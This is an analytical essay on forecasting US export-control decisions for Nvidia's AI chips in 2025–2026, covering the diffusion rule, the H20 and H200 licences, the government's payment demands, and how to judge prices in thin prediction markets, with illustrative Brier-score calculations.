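By the end of April there were clearer signs that the diffusion rule might not survive. Anthropic, which wanted strong controls, was urging the Commerce Department not to delay the rule and warned that a delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Its lengthy argument against a delay suggested that one was under consideration. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were lobbying for looser limits before the deadline, and Trump was about to visit both. A careful forecaster could have put the rule's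 chance of survival well below 50% by the first days of May using only public information.

### From the first report to the formal repeal

Bloomberg first reported the plan to scrap the diffusion rule on Wednesday 7 May. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* followed with a statement from a BIS spokesperson, who called the rule overly complex and promised to replace it with a much simpler one. From then on, a low price on the rule's survival showed only that traders had read the news.

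BIS made no formal announcement on the Thursday. It announced the rescission the following Tuesday, 13 May, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS instructed its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and planned to publish a regulation to formalise the rescission. A forecast made on 12 May would look prescient in a table of results but would be almost no evidence of foresight. A bet that BIS would announce the rescission by 9 May would have lost, although the story behind it was essentially correct.

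The press release did not repeal the rule. Commerce wrote in the web version that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one, and it later told the GAO that it had only begun the process. The Manifold author resolved the question No on the grounds that BIS had rescinded the rule in May, which was legally wrong. A trader on the same page gave a better reason, which was that refusing to enforce the rule at all "materially" reduced its enforcement, whatever BIS did later. The criteria covered such a reduction. No was the correct resolution on either view, but it would have been wrong under narrower criteria.

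Forecasters who expected the promised formal repeal to come quickly would have been wrong. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. Such a submission usually suggests that publication is near, but BIS withdrew the draft 15 days later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, the GAO found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

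The law firm Pillsbury (2026) therefore advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over a breach. The remote-access rule of November 2026 finally repealed the diffusion rule. The investment writer Gayed (2026) gives the repeal's Federal Register citation in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule restored the earlier licence requirements for the groups of countries that BIS treats as the main security risks.

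### April 2025, day by day

The H20 ban is almost the opposite case. Many people expected it in general, and hardly anyone could have known the week.

Nvidia's Chinese customers had been placing large orders for the H20 since the start of 2025, partly because of demand for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025) adds that many observers and companies thought Trump might restrict the chip, which may have led customers to order early. If so, the orders partly reflected expectations of a restriction, but they don't show how likely customers thought it was.

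| Date in April 2025 | Event | Who knew at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The week before 9 April | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attends a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | Those present |
| Wednesday 9 April | NPR, the US public broadcaster, reports that the administration has dropped its plan to restrict the H20 | Everyone |
| Wednesday 9 April | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China | Officials and some people at Nvidia |
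| Monday 14 April | The government tells Nvidia that the requirement is indefinite | Officials and some people at Nvidia |
| Tuesday 15 April | Nvidia discloses the requirement | Everyone |

The two events of 9 April are hard to reconcile. According to Reuters' *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025), which summarised the NPR story around midday, officials had worked on the controls for months and could have imposed them that week, but changed course after Nvidia promised to invest in US data centres for AI. DatacenterDynamics' *US govt decides not to further restrict Nvidia H20 exports to China* noted that it was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump directly. Yet Nvidia's quarterly results (2025) also date the government's notice to 9 April.

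NPR's sources may have been right when they talked, in which case the administration dropped the ban and revived it within about a week. Or they may have been out of date or wrong, and officials never dropped it. The difference matters for the next forecast because the first version would be evidence that the president changes course quickly, while the second would only be evidence that leaks can mislead.

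The story surprised many people in the chip industry, who had expected tighter controls, according to Fortune (2025). A forecaster who followed the news closely would have lowered their probability of a ban on the day the government imposed it. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the size of that change matters.

Suppose the forecaster thought on 8 April that the planned ban was equally likely to be on or off. Suppose a story like NPR's would appear 60% of the time if the plan was off and 10% of the time if it was on. The odds move from 1:1 to 1:6, so the chance that the plan is still on falls to about 14%. But officials who have dropped a plan can revive it. If there is a 15% chance of that before the end of April, the total probability of a ban by then is

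0.14 + 0.86 × 0.15 ≈ 0.27

A forecaster who ends at 27% scores 0.53 when the ban arrives. One who takes the story as final and goes to 2% scores 0.96, which is much worse. The available facts did not justify 2%, because the story described a finished set of controls that officials had supposedly shelved after a dinner and a promise, and such a decision could easily be reversed.

Major Chinese cloud companies still expected H20 deliveries by the end of the year, and even Nvidia's sales team in China apparently did not know about the H20 license requirement before the public did, according to the Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (2025). Since customers with billions of dollars at stake had no more warning than hobbyists on Manifold, it is hard to blame any forecaster for missing the exact date. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *Key Takeaways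 from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025), reports that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, announced a similar requirement the same week, so the few people who knew in advance were spread across at least two companies.

### What was visible before the July reversal

The government had given Nvidia a security reason for the H20 requirement, the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and the phrase "for the indefinite future" made the decision sound settled. After the May announcement, Steptoe, another law firm, judged in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, But AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* that some form of strict export controls would persist. BIS had warned in the announcement against letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

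Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Globalt, wasn't hopeful either. In late May, he said in Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025) that it was reasonable to ask whether the H20 had any market in China under this administration. In its guidance for the quarter, Nvidia assumed it would lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue. The guidance is weaker evidence of pessimism than it seems, because a company has good reason to leave out sales it can't legally make, even if it privately puts the chance of a reversal at, say, 40%.

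Officials then seemed unwilling to lift the H20 ban. Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, indicated on CNBC that an easing of other chip controls would not extend to the H20. Wccftech's *U.S. Unlikely To Lift H20 AI Accelerator Export Restrictions On China* concluded that Nvidia's H20 business in China was probably over. In his Senate testimony, Bessent had also ruled out trading the H20 for rare earths.

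The main evidence on the other side was the pattern of the trade talks. American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. Within weeks of the May announcement, the administration reportedly began requiring licences for sales of chip-design software to China, as Fortune (2025) noted in mid-June. After London, Washington said it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to Chinese rare earths. So by the end of June anyone could see that the administration was willing to trade away some export controls, whatever it had said about this one.

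Rhodium Group reports that Huang met Trump on 10 July. Nvidia announced its assurances four days later. The meeting would have been a useful sign for anyone who heard of it in time, although Huang had also met people close to the president in April, and a ban had followed.

Asked why the administration had changed its mind, Bessent said the H20 control had been a bargaining tool in Geneva and London, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Policy experts cited by S&P Global also read the reversal as an exchange for rare earths. Lutnick gave the administration's argument about keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips, according to TechCentral.

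If Bessent's later account is right, his earlier denial and Hassett's remarks should barely have moved forecasts. A negotiator has strong reason to call something non-negotiable whether or not he intends to trade it away, so such statements are about equally likely in both cases. They probably still moved many people's forecasts a good deal, since there was little else to go on.

### The questions that nobody asked

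Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative appear to have had no question open on the H20 before the April ban, and none before July on whether the ban would be lifted. It's unclear whether Kalshi listed either kind of question. Given its criteria, RAND's 2025 question on new controls could not have been affected by either H20 decision.

These sites had no question on an H20 ban in March 2025, so they offered no probability of one, even though the possibility was widely discussed in the industry. It would be unfair to count this gap in coverage as a failed forecast, but just as wrong to leave it out and report only that the markets had a decent record on the questions they did cover.

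Manifold did have a related market on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. *US bans TSMC from selling advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies* covered whether Washington would, before the end of 2025, require TSMC to obtain a licence for all such sales, with no presumption of approval. An early price was 54%, with four traders. By 22 April, a week after the H20 disclosure, the price was 60%, with 12 traders. It later fell to 3%, with 28 traders, which suggests that Washington imposed no such requirement. If the market resolved No, the 60% price scores 0.36.

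The first H20 market seems to have opened only after the reversal was public. Traders in Manifold's *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* (2025) bet on whether the law would prohibit Nvidia from exporting the chip to China on 31 August. One copy of the page shows a probability of 20%, with 15 traders, and a later copy shows 10%, with 19 traders.

The market should have resolved No, as traders expected, because the criteria called for a No if any export licence was in effect on the day, and the government began granting licences in August. The later copy, saved in mid-September, showed no verdict. If the answer was No, the two prices score 0.04 and 0.01. But traders were predicting whether a recent decision would last six or seven weeks. Their prices are no evidence that anyone foresaw the decision, so the scores shouldn't appear in a table under "July 2025 reversal".

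The market's description also contained a potentially serious error. It stated that Nvidia had received approval to resume sales, when Nvidia had only received assurances that approval would come. If BIS had still granted no licence by September, the licence requirement would have remained in force, and traders would have had to argue about whether that was a legal prohibition. A few points of the 10% may have come from traders betting on that dispute.

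These examples, like the A800 question of 2023, which Good Judgment Open wrote after a newspaper report, show that people write questions about what is already in the news. A reversal, almost by definition, changes a policy that had stopped being news because it seemed settled, so forecasting sites are least likely to have a question open when it would be most informative.

### Unpredictable, or badly predicted?

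Two explanations for the surprise are common. One is that nobody could have predicted the decisions from public facts. The other is that people could have, at least roughly, but gave too little weight to the president's tendency to reverse himself.

The argument that the reversals were unpredictable is that very few people make the decisions. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Huang had found a way past the bureaucracy to make deals directly with the president. If a chip decision depends on one conversation, outsiders lack the most important information for predicting it. After the government attached a 15% payment to the H20 licences, Jennifer Lind, who studies international relations at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that the decisions now came from "political whim and personalist politics". In April, even the affected customers didn't know the H20 ban was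 coming.

This explains why nobody could predict the date, but it doesn't justify a forecast of 2%. Someone who has no idea what a changeable president will do next should be unsure, and giving a reversal a very low probability means being confident that he will do nothing. A former official who served under both Trump and Biden described the setting to The Wire China as first and foremost "transactional", which is useful to know even without seeing any of the transactions.

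The difference shows up in the scores. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the administration reverses 30% of its apparently settled chip decisions within six months. Over many such decisions, forecasters would average:

| Forecast of a reversal | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 5% every time | 0.27 |
| 30% every time | 0.21 |
| 60% for the riskiest four in ten, 10% for the rest, and right about both groups | 0.15 |

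If the decisions can't be predicted from public facts, nobody can reliably score better than 0.21, but anyone who knows the general rate of reversals can reach it. If forecasters give too little weight to Trump's habits, they will score near 0.27. If some forecasters consistently score as low as 0.15, the public facts did contain warnings about particular decisions, and the other forecasters missed them.

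The two explanations apply unequally to the three decisions of 2025. Unpredictability is a weak explanation for missing the diffusion rule's reversal, because the rule had a deadline, the lobbying campaign against it was well known and the new president had no attachment to it. It is a much better explanation for missing the timing of the H20 ban. The July reversal falls between the two. In late June, a reasonable forecaster might have put the chance of H20 licences by the end of the year at perhaps one in four or one in three because of the London deal, and would still have been surprised in July.

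The few Manifold prices don't fit the second explanation especially well. Traders who underrated Trump's willingness to change course should have been too confident that policy would stay the same. The 66% on the diffusion rule may fit that pattern. But in the TSMC market, traders put a 60% chance on further tightening just after one tightening had become public, and the next big move on China loosened controls. It looks more as though traders expected the latest trend to continue. With a dozen traders in one market and half a dozen in the other, the prices could also just be noise.

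Better evidence would have to come from several places:

- Many forecasts made while a policy looked settled, including the cases where it stayed settled. If the events that people put at 10% happen about 10% of the time, forecasters understood the risk of a reversal and were merely unlucky in 2025. If such events happen 30% of the time, they underrated it.
- Dated prices around a false or short-lived report, such as NPR's. A fall from 50% to 25% would have been a measured response. A fall to 2% would suggest that traders treated one change of plan as the last.
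- The same people beating the crowd repeatedly on new reversals, with reasons that they wrote down beforehand. Luck doesn't usually repeat with an explanation attached.
- Trading between a private notice and its disclosure. A price that climbed from 9 to 15 April against the public news would point to a leak, and nobody should credit the crowd for it.

Forecasting sites could collect most of this by asking whether each major chip decision will be reversed, and opening the question on the day the decision becomes public, before anyone has a reason to expect a reversal. On 16 April 2025, for example, a site could have asked whether the government would grant any licence to sell the H20 to China within six months. The question would have seemed dull because the answer looked like an obvious No, but it would have resolved Yes in August.

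## Forecasting licences that carry a payment to the government: H20 at 15%, H200 at 25%

In August 2025 the US government made 15% of the revenue a condition of the H20 licences, which forecasters had little reason to expect. In December Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 on similar terms, at 25%. Neither arrangement fit a forecast that considered only whether the ban would stay or end. US approval also did less for sales than the headlines suggested. Nvidia sold no H200s to China for months after the decision, then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in one quarter before sales stopped.

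### The 15% on the H20

Nvidia did not mention a payment when it announced on 14 July 2025 that H20 licences were coming. In August the administration announced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers and to take 15% of the proceeds, according to Fortune (2025). Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had asked Huang for 20% and that they had settled on 15%, a number nobody could have forecast from public information.

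It was doubtful whether the payments were legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The administration could have argued that the constitutional ban didn't apply, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and a chip shipped from there to China isn't exported from any state. That argument doesn't address the ban on fees. Officials could have called the payment voluntary, but money that a company hands over to get a licence looks a lot like a fee. Nvidia warned of possible litigation in its quarterly filing, as Fortune (2025) reported on 28 August. The company had little reason to sue, since it might have lost the licences if it won.

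Very little of the arrangement was in force by late August 2025. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors on 27 August that officials expected the payment but the government had not published a regulation codifying it. Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that the government began reviewing licence applications in late July and that some Chinese customers had received licences in the few weeks before the call. (Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2026 was mostly calendar 2025.) Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under those licences. Fortune dated the first licences to July, apparently mistaking the start of the review for the start of approvals. That error could have produced the wrong answer to a forecasting question with a 31 July deadline.

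The big orders never came, and Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to the software company VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's next earnings call. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress reported total revenue of $57 billion for the quarter. Even if the government had collected 15% of those H20 sales, it would have received about $7.5 million.

So the forecast for a payment, as for a ban, depends on which stage of the event the question covers. The answer to "Will Trump demand a share of H20 revenue?" was clearly Yes by mid-August. The answer to "Will BIS publish a regulation requiring one?" was still No two weeks later, and "Will the government receive $100 million from it by the end of October?" had no realistic chance of a Yes.

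### The 25% on the H200

Trump announced the H200 decision after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters. Allowing H200 sales was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, which Tang and Tran describe as about a sixth as powerful as the H200.

The administration also found a better legal form for the H200 payment and published it, which it had not done for the H20 payment. The January 2026 rule sends the chips through an American testing laboratory before they are exported, so the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff instead of an export tax. Someone could still argue in court that chips brought into the country only to be sent out again aren't really imports, and that the tariff is a disguised export tax.

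| | H20 | H200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate | 15% | 25% |
| Charged on | Revenue from licensed sales | Chips entering the United States for testing |
| Legal form | An expectation that officials expressed to Nvidia | An import duty, proclaimed on 14 January 2026 |
| Published? | Not by 27 August 2025 | Yes |
| Best quarter for sales | About $50 million of H20s, in the quarter to October 2025 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026 |

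The payment's legal form could determine how a badly worded question resolves. "Will Nvidia share its H200 revenue with the US government?" would arguably resolve No, because paying an import tariff is not sharing revenue. A question writer who wants to cover both revenue shares and tariffs has to say that any payment tied to the sale counts, whatever its legal form.

Tang and Tran report that, besides the tariff, the January rule requires a licence holder to identify the chips' eventual users, restrict resale and disclose who might use the chips remotely. They doubt that anyone can check much of this once the chips are in China. They also cite an estimate that the volume cap, which is half of equivalent shipments to American users, would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make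 in 2026. Chinese purchases stayed so far below the cap that it made no difference, but a forecaster in January could easily have spent a lot of effort on it.

### Leaving room for a third outcome

The 2025 questions on RAND and Manifold were about whether a control would begin, survive or end. None listed a payment as a possible answer, though a forecaster could still have predicted one in a comment or a private note.

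A reasonable forecaster could have allowed for a payment or some other unusual condition. In June 2025 the administration had let Nippon Steel buy US Steel on condition that the government received a "golden share", with a veto over some of US Steel's decisions. Trump was plainly willing to demand something in return for a government permission. In July, 10% for "H20 licences with some unusual condition attached" would have been a good forecast, and 10% for a payment specifically would have been an excellent one. In December, forecasters had much less excuse for missing the payment. The last big chip approval had come with a demand for money, so most of the probability they gave to H200 approval should have gone to approval with a payment.

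A Yes/No question about whether the government will grant a licence gives no credit for predicting that it will demand a payment. Suppose that in early July 2025 two forecasters both give a 35% chance that the government will grant an H20 licence by the end of the year. Forecaster A expects ordinary licences, while forecaster B suspects that Trump will want something in return. The forecasts are invented, and the scores treat the 15% demand as a payment.

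| Outcome by 31 December 2025 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No H20 licence | 65% | 65% |
| A licence without a payment | 33% | 15% |
| A licence with a payment | 2% | 20% |
| Brier score if the question is only "any licence?" | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Brier score over all three outcomes | 1.49 | 1.09 |

The last row adds up the squared gaps for the three outcomes, so its scores range from 0 to 2 and can't be compared with those in the row above. A and B tie on the Yes/No question, but B does clearly better with three outcomes, and its forecast would have been more useful to a company estimating its profit on the H20.

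There are a few ways to write a question that would have caught the payment:

- Add an "other" option. This needs no imagination from the question writer, which is its great advantage, since the writer probably hasn't thought of a payment either. But "other" is vague. Somebody who put 15% on it because they expected Nvidia to design a weaker chip gets the same credit as somebody who expected a revenue share.
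- Ask about conditions directly, for example "If the government grants an H20 licence in 2025, will it demand a payment?", and cancel the question if there is no licence. A's numbers imply 6% for this and B's imply 57%, so it isolates the one thing they disagree about.
- Ask for a number. "What share of the sale will the government demand?" has 0% as a possible answer and would have worked for both chips.

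The "other" option is the best of these until a payment has happened somewhere, and a conditional question is probably the best after that. The sites could easily offer both.

### The Metaculus question on better chips

After the H200 decision, about 1,800 forecasters took part in Metaculus' question *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed to be exported to China*, compared with a dozen or so traders in Manifold's chip markets. The question had a deadline of 14 March 2026 and resolved No.

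The No resolution is weak evidence that forecasters had foresight, because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for faster chips such as the B200. From 13 January, a Yes would have required a second big concession within two months of the first. The probabilities worth scoring are those from before 13 January and, if the question was already open, from before Trump's announcement on 8 December.

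"Better than the H200" is also ambiguous. The rule's ceiling for case-by-case review is well above the H200's total processing performance. If Nvidia had designed a chip just under that ceiling, as it did under earlier limits with the A800 and the H20, the chip would have been faster than the H200, and BIS could have licensed it without changing any rule. Two months was too short for this to happen, but a similar question with a 2027 deadline should cover the possibility.

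Metaculus users attached news stories to the question and marked whether each made a Yes more or less likely. They marked China's block on the H200 as making it less likely. They may be right, but the case that the block made a Yes more likely is at least as good.

The question was about what Washington would allow. Beijing may have refused the H200 to hold out for a better chip, and if so, the refusal gave the administration a reason to offer a faster one. News about Chinese import policy can move a forecast of American export policy in either direction, so forecasters need to decide which direction before they change their probability.

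### What happened to the H200 after approval

In late December 2025, Tom's Hardware reported, in a story on the Metaculus page, that Nvidia was preparing to ship 82,000 chips to China. By 17 January the Guardian was reporting that China had blocked the H200, and in early February Huang said that the Chinese government had not approved imports.

On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). This was eleven weeks after Trump's announcement and six weeks after the rule.

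Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio, and that it told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They suggest that China may have been using H200 imports as leverage in wider negotiations, or delaying while it settled its domestic policy. They expected it to let in enough chips to ease shortages without letting its companies become dependent on them. That was a good forecast. According to Reuters, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies eventually obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in early November, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports.

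The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October had covered 600,000 chips, the price would have been $4,000 each, far too low for an H200, so Nvidia can't have booked most of them as sales to China that quarter. The chips may have been unsold stock or belonged to someone else, or the figure may be too high. A question about chips "reaching" China could also have been ambiguous about whether Hong Kong counted, because American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, while Beijing was still keeping the chips out of the mainland.

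Nvidia's published outlook was no help in forecasting any of this:

| Quarter ending | China data-centre computing revenue in Nvidia's outlook | What Nvidia then reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | None assumed | No H200 shipments yet |
| 26 July 2026 | None assumed | Hopper shipments to China below 1% of $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue |
| 25 October 2026 | None assumed | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales |
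| January 2027 | No licensed Hopper sales included | Not yet known |

Nvidia wrote in its August outlook that it was "not assuming" any data-centre revenue from China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, read this as a forecast of zero, as many people did, but it is a weaker statement. Like the H20 guidance of May 2025, it is weak evidence of what the company privately expected. Anyone who relied on the outlook to put the chance of $1 billion in China sales that quarter near zero was badly wrong.

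"Below 1%" could still mean several hundred million dollars of sales in the July quarter, since 1% of $89.0 billion is $890 million. The rise to $2.4 billion in the October quarter was a big change for forecasters of China policy, but a small one for most of Nvidia's shareholders, because it was only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the period.

### The halt and the remote-access rule

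On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. This statement about actual shipments was stronger evidence than the earlier outlooks, which had only described what the company was willing to count on. She did not say why shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent.

Huang had resigned the week before, while facing allegations of extramarital affairs, including one with an alleged Chinese spy. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that the company's China sales faced more scrutiny as a result. On the day of the halt, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national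 security dynamics" were changing the company's market (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

The change of leadership looks like the most likely trigger, because Beijing had been resisting since January and Nvidia had just had its best quarter for licensed sales. Beijing's resistance probably made the decision easier, since Nvidia was giving up a market where it could sell only a small part of what Washington allowed.

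The other candidate is the remote-access rule, which BIS had released two days earlier. The timing is suggestive, but the rule targeted rented computing power, and none of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists withdraws the H200 licensing policy. So "Will the US revoke permission for H200 sales in 2026?" could have stayed at No throughout November even as the sales ended.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, depending on whom they serve. A data centre in Norway is covered if it rents enough computing power to a Chinese company. The computing power of linked sites is added together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two connected buildings. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. The press account in *Commerce moves to place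 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes restrictions on exports to data centres in countries under a US arms embargo.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or they "face future export restrictions". Johnson reports that Lutnick added the licence requirements for Indonesia and four other countries because he judged that chips sent there carried a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

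The rule could even have helped Nvidia's direct sales. Tang and Tran had pointed out in February that Chinese companies might try to buy more hardware if Washington restricted access to rented chips while leaving some chips on sale. Those companies would then have pressed Beijing harder to release the H200s in Hong Kong. Nvidia stopped shipping before there was evidence either way.

### Three decisions before a sale

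A licensed chip sale in China requires Washington to permit the sale, Beijing to permit the import, and Nvidia to ship, and each of these steps has failed at least once.

| Decision | H20 | H200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington permits | Not from April 2025 until the first licences in August | Not until the rule of January 2026, with the first licences in February |
| Beijing permits | Restricted purchases after the licences arrived | Let in limited numbers and withheld approval for large-scale imports |
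| Nvidia ships | Had shipped nothing under its licences by 27 August 2025 | Stopped by 17 November 2026 |

The probability of a sale is the product of three probabilities:

P(sale) = P(Washington permits) × P(Beijing permits, if Washington does) × P(Nvidia ships, if both do)

On 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's announcement, a forecaster might have estimated the chance that Nvidia would sell any H200s to China by the end of February. If the three estimates were 90%, 40% and 60% (again, invented numbers), their product would be about 22%. Nvidia made no such sales by then, so this forecast would score 0.05, compared with 0.81 for someone who read the headline and answered 90%.

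With a deadline at the end of October 2026, all three estimates should be higher because each party has more time to act. Estimates of 95%, 75% and 90% multiply to 64%, and the answer was Yes. The size of the sale matters as much as the date. By October, Beijing's permission was close to certain for a few tens of thousands of chips but still missing for several hundred thousand, so a question about "any sale" needs a very different estimate for Beijing's permission than one about "$10 billion of sales".

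Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because each decision affects the others. Tang and Tran argue that the more monitoring Washington attaches to a chip, the more China worries about espionage and the more reason it has to rely on its own chips. The testing and disclosure rules that made the H200 licences acceptable to Washington may therefore have made Beijing less willing to allow the imports. Nvidia's decision depends on both governments, because it has to book production capacity long before it delivers and will hesitate to do that for a market that either government could close.

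After the halt, Nvidia's licensed sales to China next quarter depend mostly on whether it decides to start shipping again. If Beijing released every H200 in Hong Kong, a forecaster should raise the sales estimate only to the extent that the release makes Nvidia more likely to resume shipping.

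## Judging a price when little money is behind it

By 2026 traders could bet on several of the steps between a decision in Washington and a chip's arrival in a Chinese data centre, but most of these markets were tiny. In late May, traders had a total of $1,268 at stake in open positions on Kalshi's contract on the delivery of an H200 to mainland China. The contract's price was shown as a percentage, just like that of a contract on a presidential election, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much money is behind it.

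### Six checks, in order

The first things to check are the bid, which is the highest price a buyer offers, and the ask, which is the lowest a seller accepts, because the headline percentage may be neither. According to its documentation, Polymarket displays the midpoint, so a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 appear as 37%. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, it displays the price of the last trade instead, and that trade may be weeks old. Someone who puts the chance anywhere between 34% and 40% has no reason to buy or sell, so the quote is consistent with any probability in that range.

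A midpoint can also move without a trade. On 25 April 2026, Orrery's *Will Export-control chip security become law this year?* showed a Polymarket contract at a 36% probability, down 16.5 points in 24 hours, although nobody had traded it in that time. Somebody had probably cancelled or changed an order.

Recent volume is the next thing to check. The total since the market opened is a poor guide to whether anyone is still paying attention, and some of it may come from trades that carry almost no information. In the last hours of one Polymarket contract, a trader paid about $2,023 for 2,025 No contracts at 99.9 cents, to make about $2. That added about as much to the volume as buying 20,000 contracts at 10 cents, which would have been a much bolder bet.

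The third check is the number of traders. Polymarket's trades are public, so outside sites can count the accounts, although one person may have several. Kalshi's public trade records don't identify traders, so this check usually isn't possible there.

Fourth is the cost of moving the price, which depends on the orders waiting to be filled. Suppose a contract last traded at 7 cents and these are the only offers to sell Yes (the numbers are invented):

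| Price | Contracts on offer | What a buyer takes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cents | 50 | 50 | $5.00 |
| 25 cents | 40 | 40 | $10.00 |
| 79 cents | 100 | 1 | $0.79 |

One person has raised the last traded price from 7% to 79% by spending $15.79. If the buyer thought 7% was right, their expected loss is about $9.

The fifth check is what it costs to correct a wrong price. Kalshi charges 7% × price × (1 − price) per contract, according to the trading site NexusFi, which is at most 1.75 cents. The money is also tied up until the contract settles. On 27 May the H200 delivery contract had a bid of 80 cents and an ask of 86, with about seven months to go. The range of beliefs that gave a trader no reason to act was wider than those two prices suggest:

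| Costs included | Beliefs that give no reason to trade |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% to 86% |
| Fees | 79% to 87% |
| Fees, and a return of 15% a year on money held until January | 77% to 95% |

The last row slightly overstates the cost of buying Yes, because Kalshi closes the contract early if the chips arrive, while a holder of No has to wait until the end of the year. That wait also keeps very low Yes prices above the probability traders assign to the event. Someone who buys No at 97 cents in May can earn 3% by January, hardly more than a savings account pays, so a Yes price of 3 cents may mean that traders think the event is practically impossible.

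The last check is to compare the price with prices on other venues. This is only useful if the contracts have the same rules. A gap between two prices doesn't always mean that traders disagree, as the contracts on a chip-licensing law show.

### The H200 delivery contract

For Kalshi's market to resolve Yes, a "Source Agency", such as a major news outlet, Nvidia or the Commerce Department, had to confirm that at least one H200 had physically arrived in mainland China before 1 January 2027. Deliveries to Hong Kong didn't count, nor did licences, orders or payments.

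*Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026), a page by the market-analysis vendor Octagon AI, reports that the price rose from 7% to 79% on 19 May. It attributes the rise to the US clearances for Chinese buyers in one paragraph and finds no explanation in another. Reuters had reported the clearances on 14 May, so they are a poor explanation for a jump five days later. Most other news that month, such as Beijing's continuing refusal to let the chips in, suggested the market would resolve No.

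| Date in 2026 | Price of Yes or event |
| --- | --- |
| 14 May | Reuters reports that Washington has cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s |
| 19 May | Price goes from 7% to 79% |
| 27 May | 80%, with a bid of 80 and an ask of 86 |
| 3 June | 65% |
| 14 July | A US official tells Congress that "very few" H200s have been shipped |
| 18 August | The *Financial Times* reports that small batches have entered mainland China |

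Even the date of the jump is slightly doubtful. Octagon AI's summary of the traders' comments gives a market price of 8%, but it also mentions a trader who lost confidence after Huang's mid-May trip to China and the Nvidia earnings report that followed. Either the price was still low around the time of the supposed jump, or the 8% figure was out of date.

Trading was light. Octagon AI puts total volume at 6,992 by 27 May, and ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?* puts it at $5,340 a week later. A running total can't fall, so the first number is presumably in contracts, though Octagon AI also prints it with a dollar sign. Traders exchanged $161 on the day before the 65% quote. The 15-point fall since 27 May is therefore no better supported than the rise.

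#### How it probably settled

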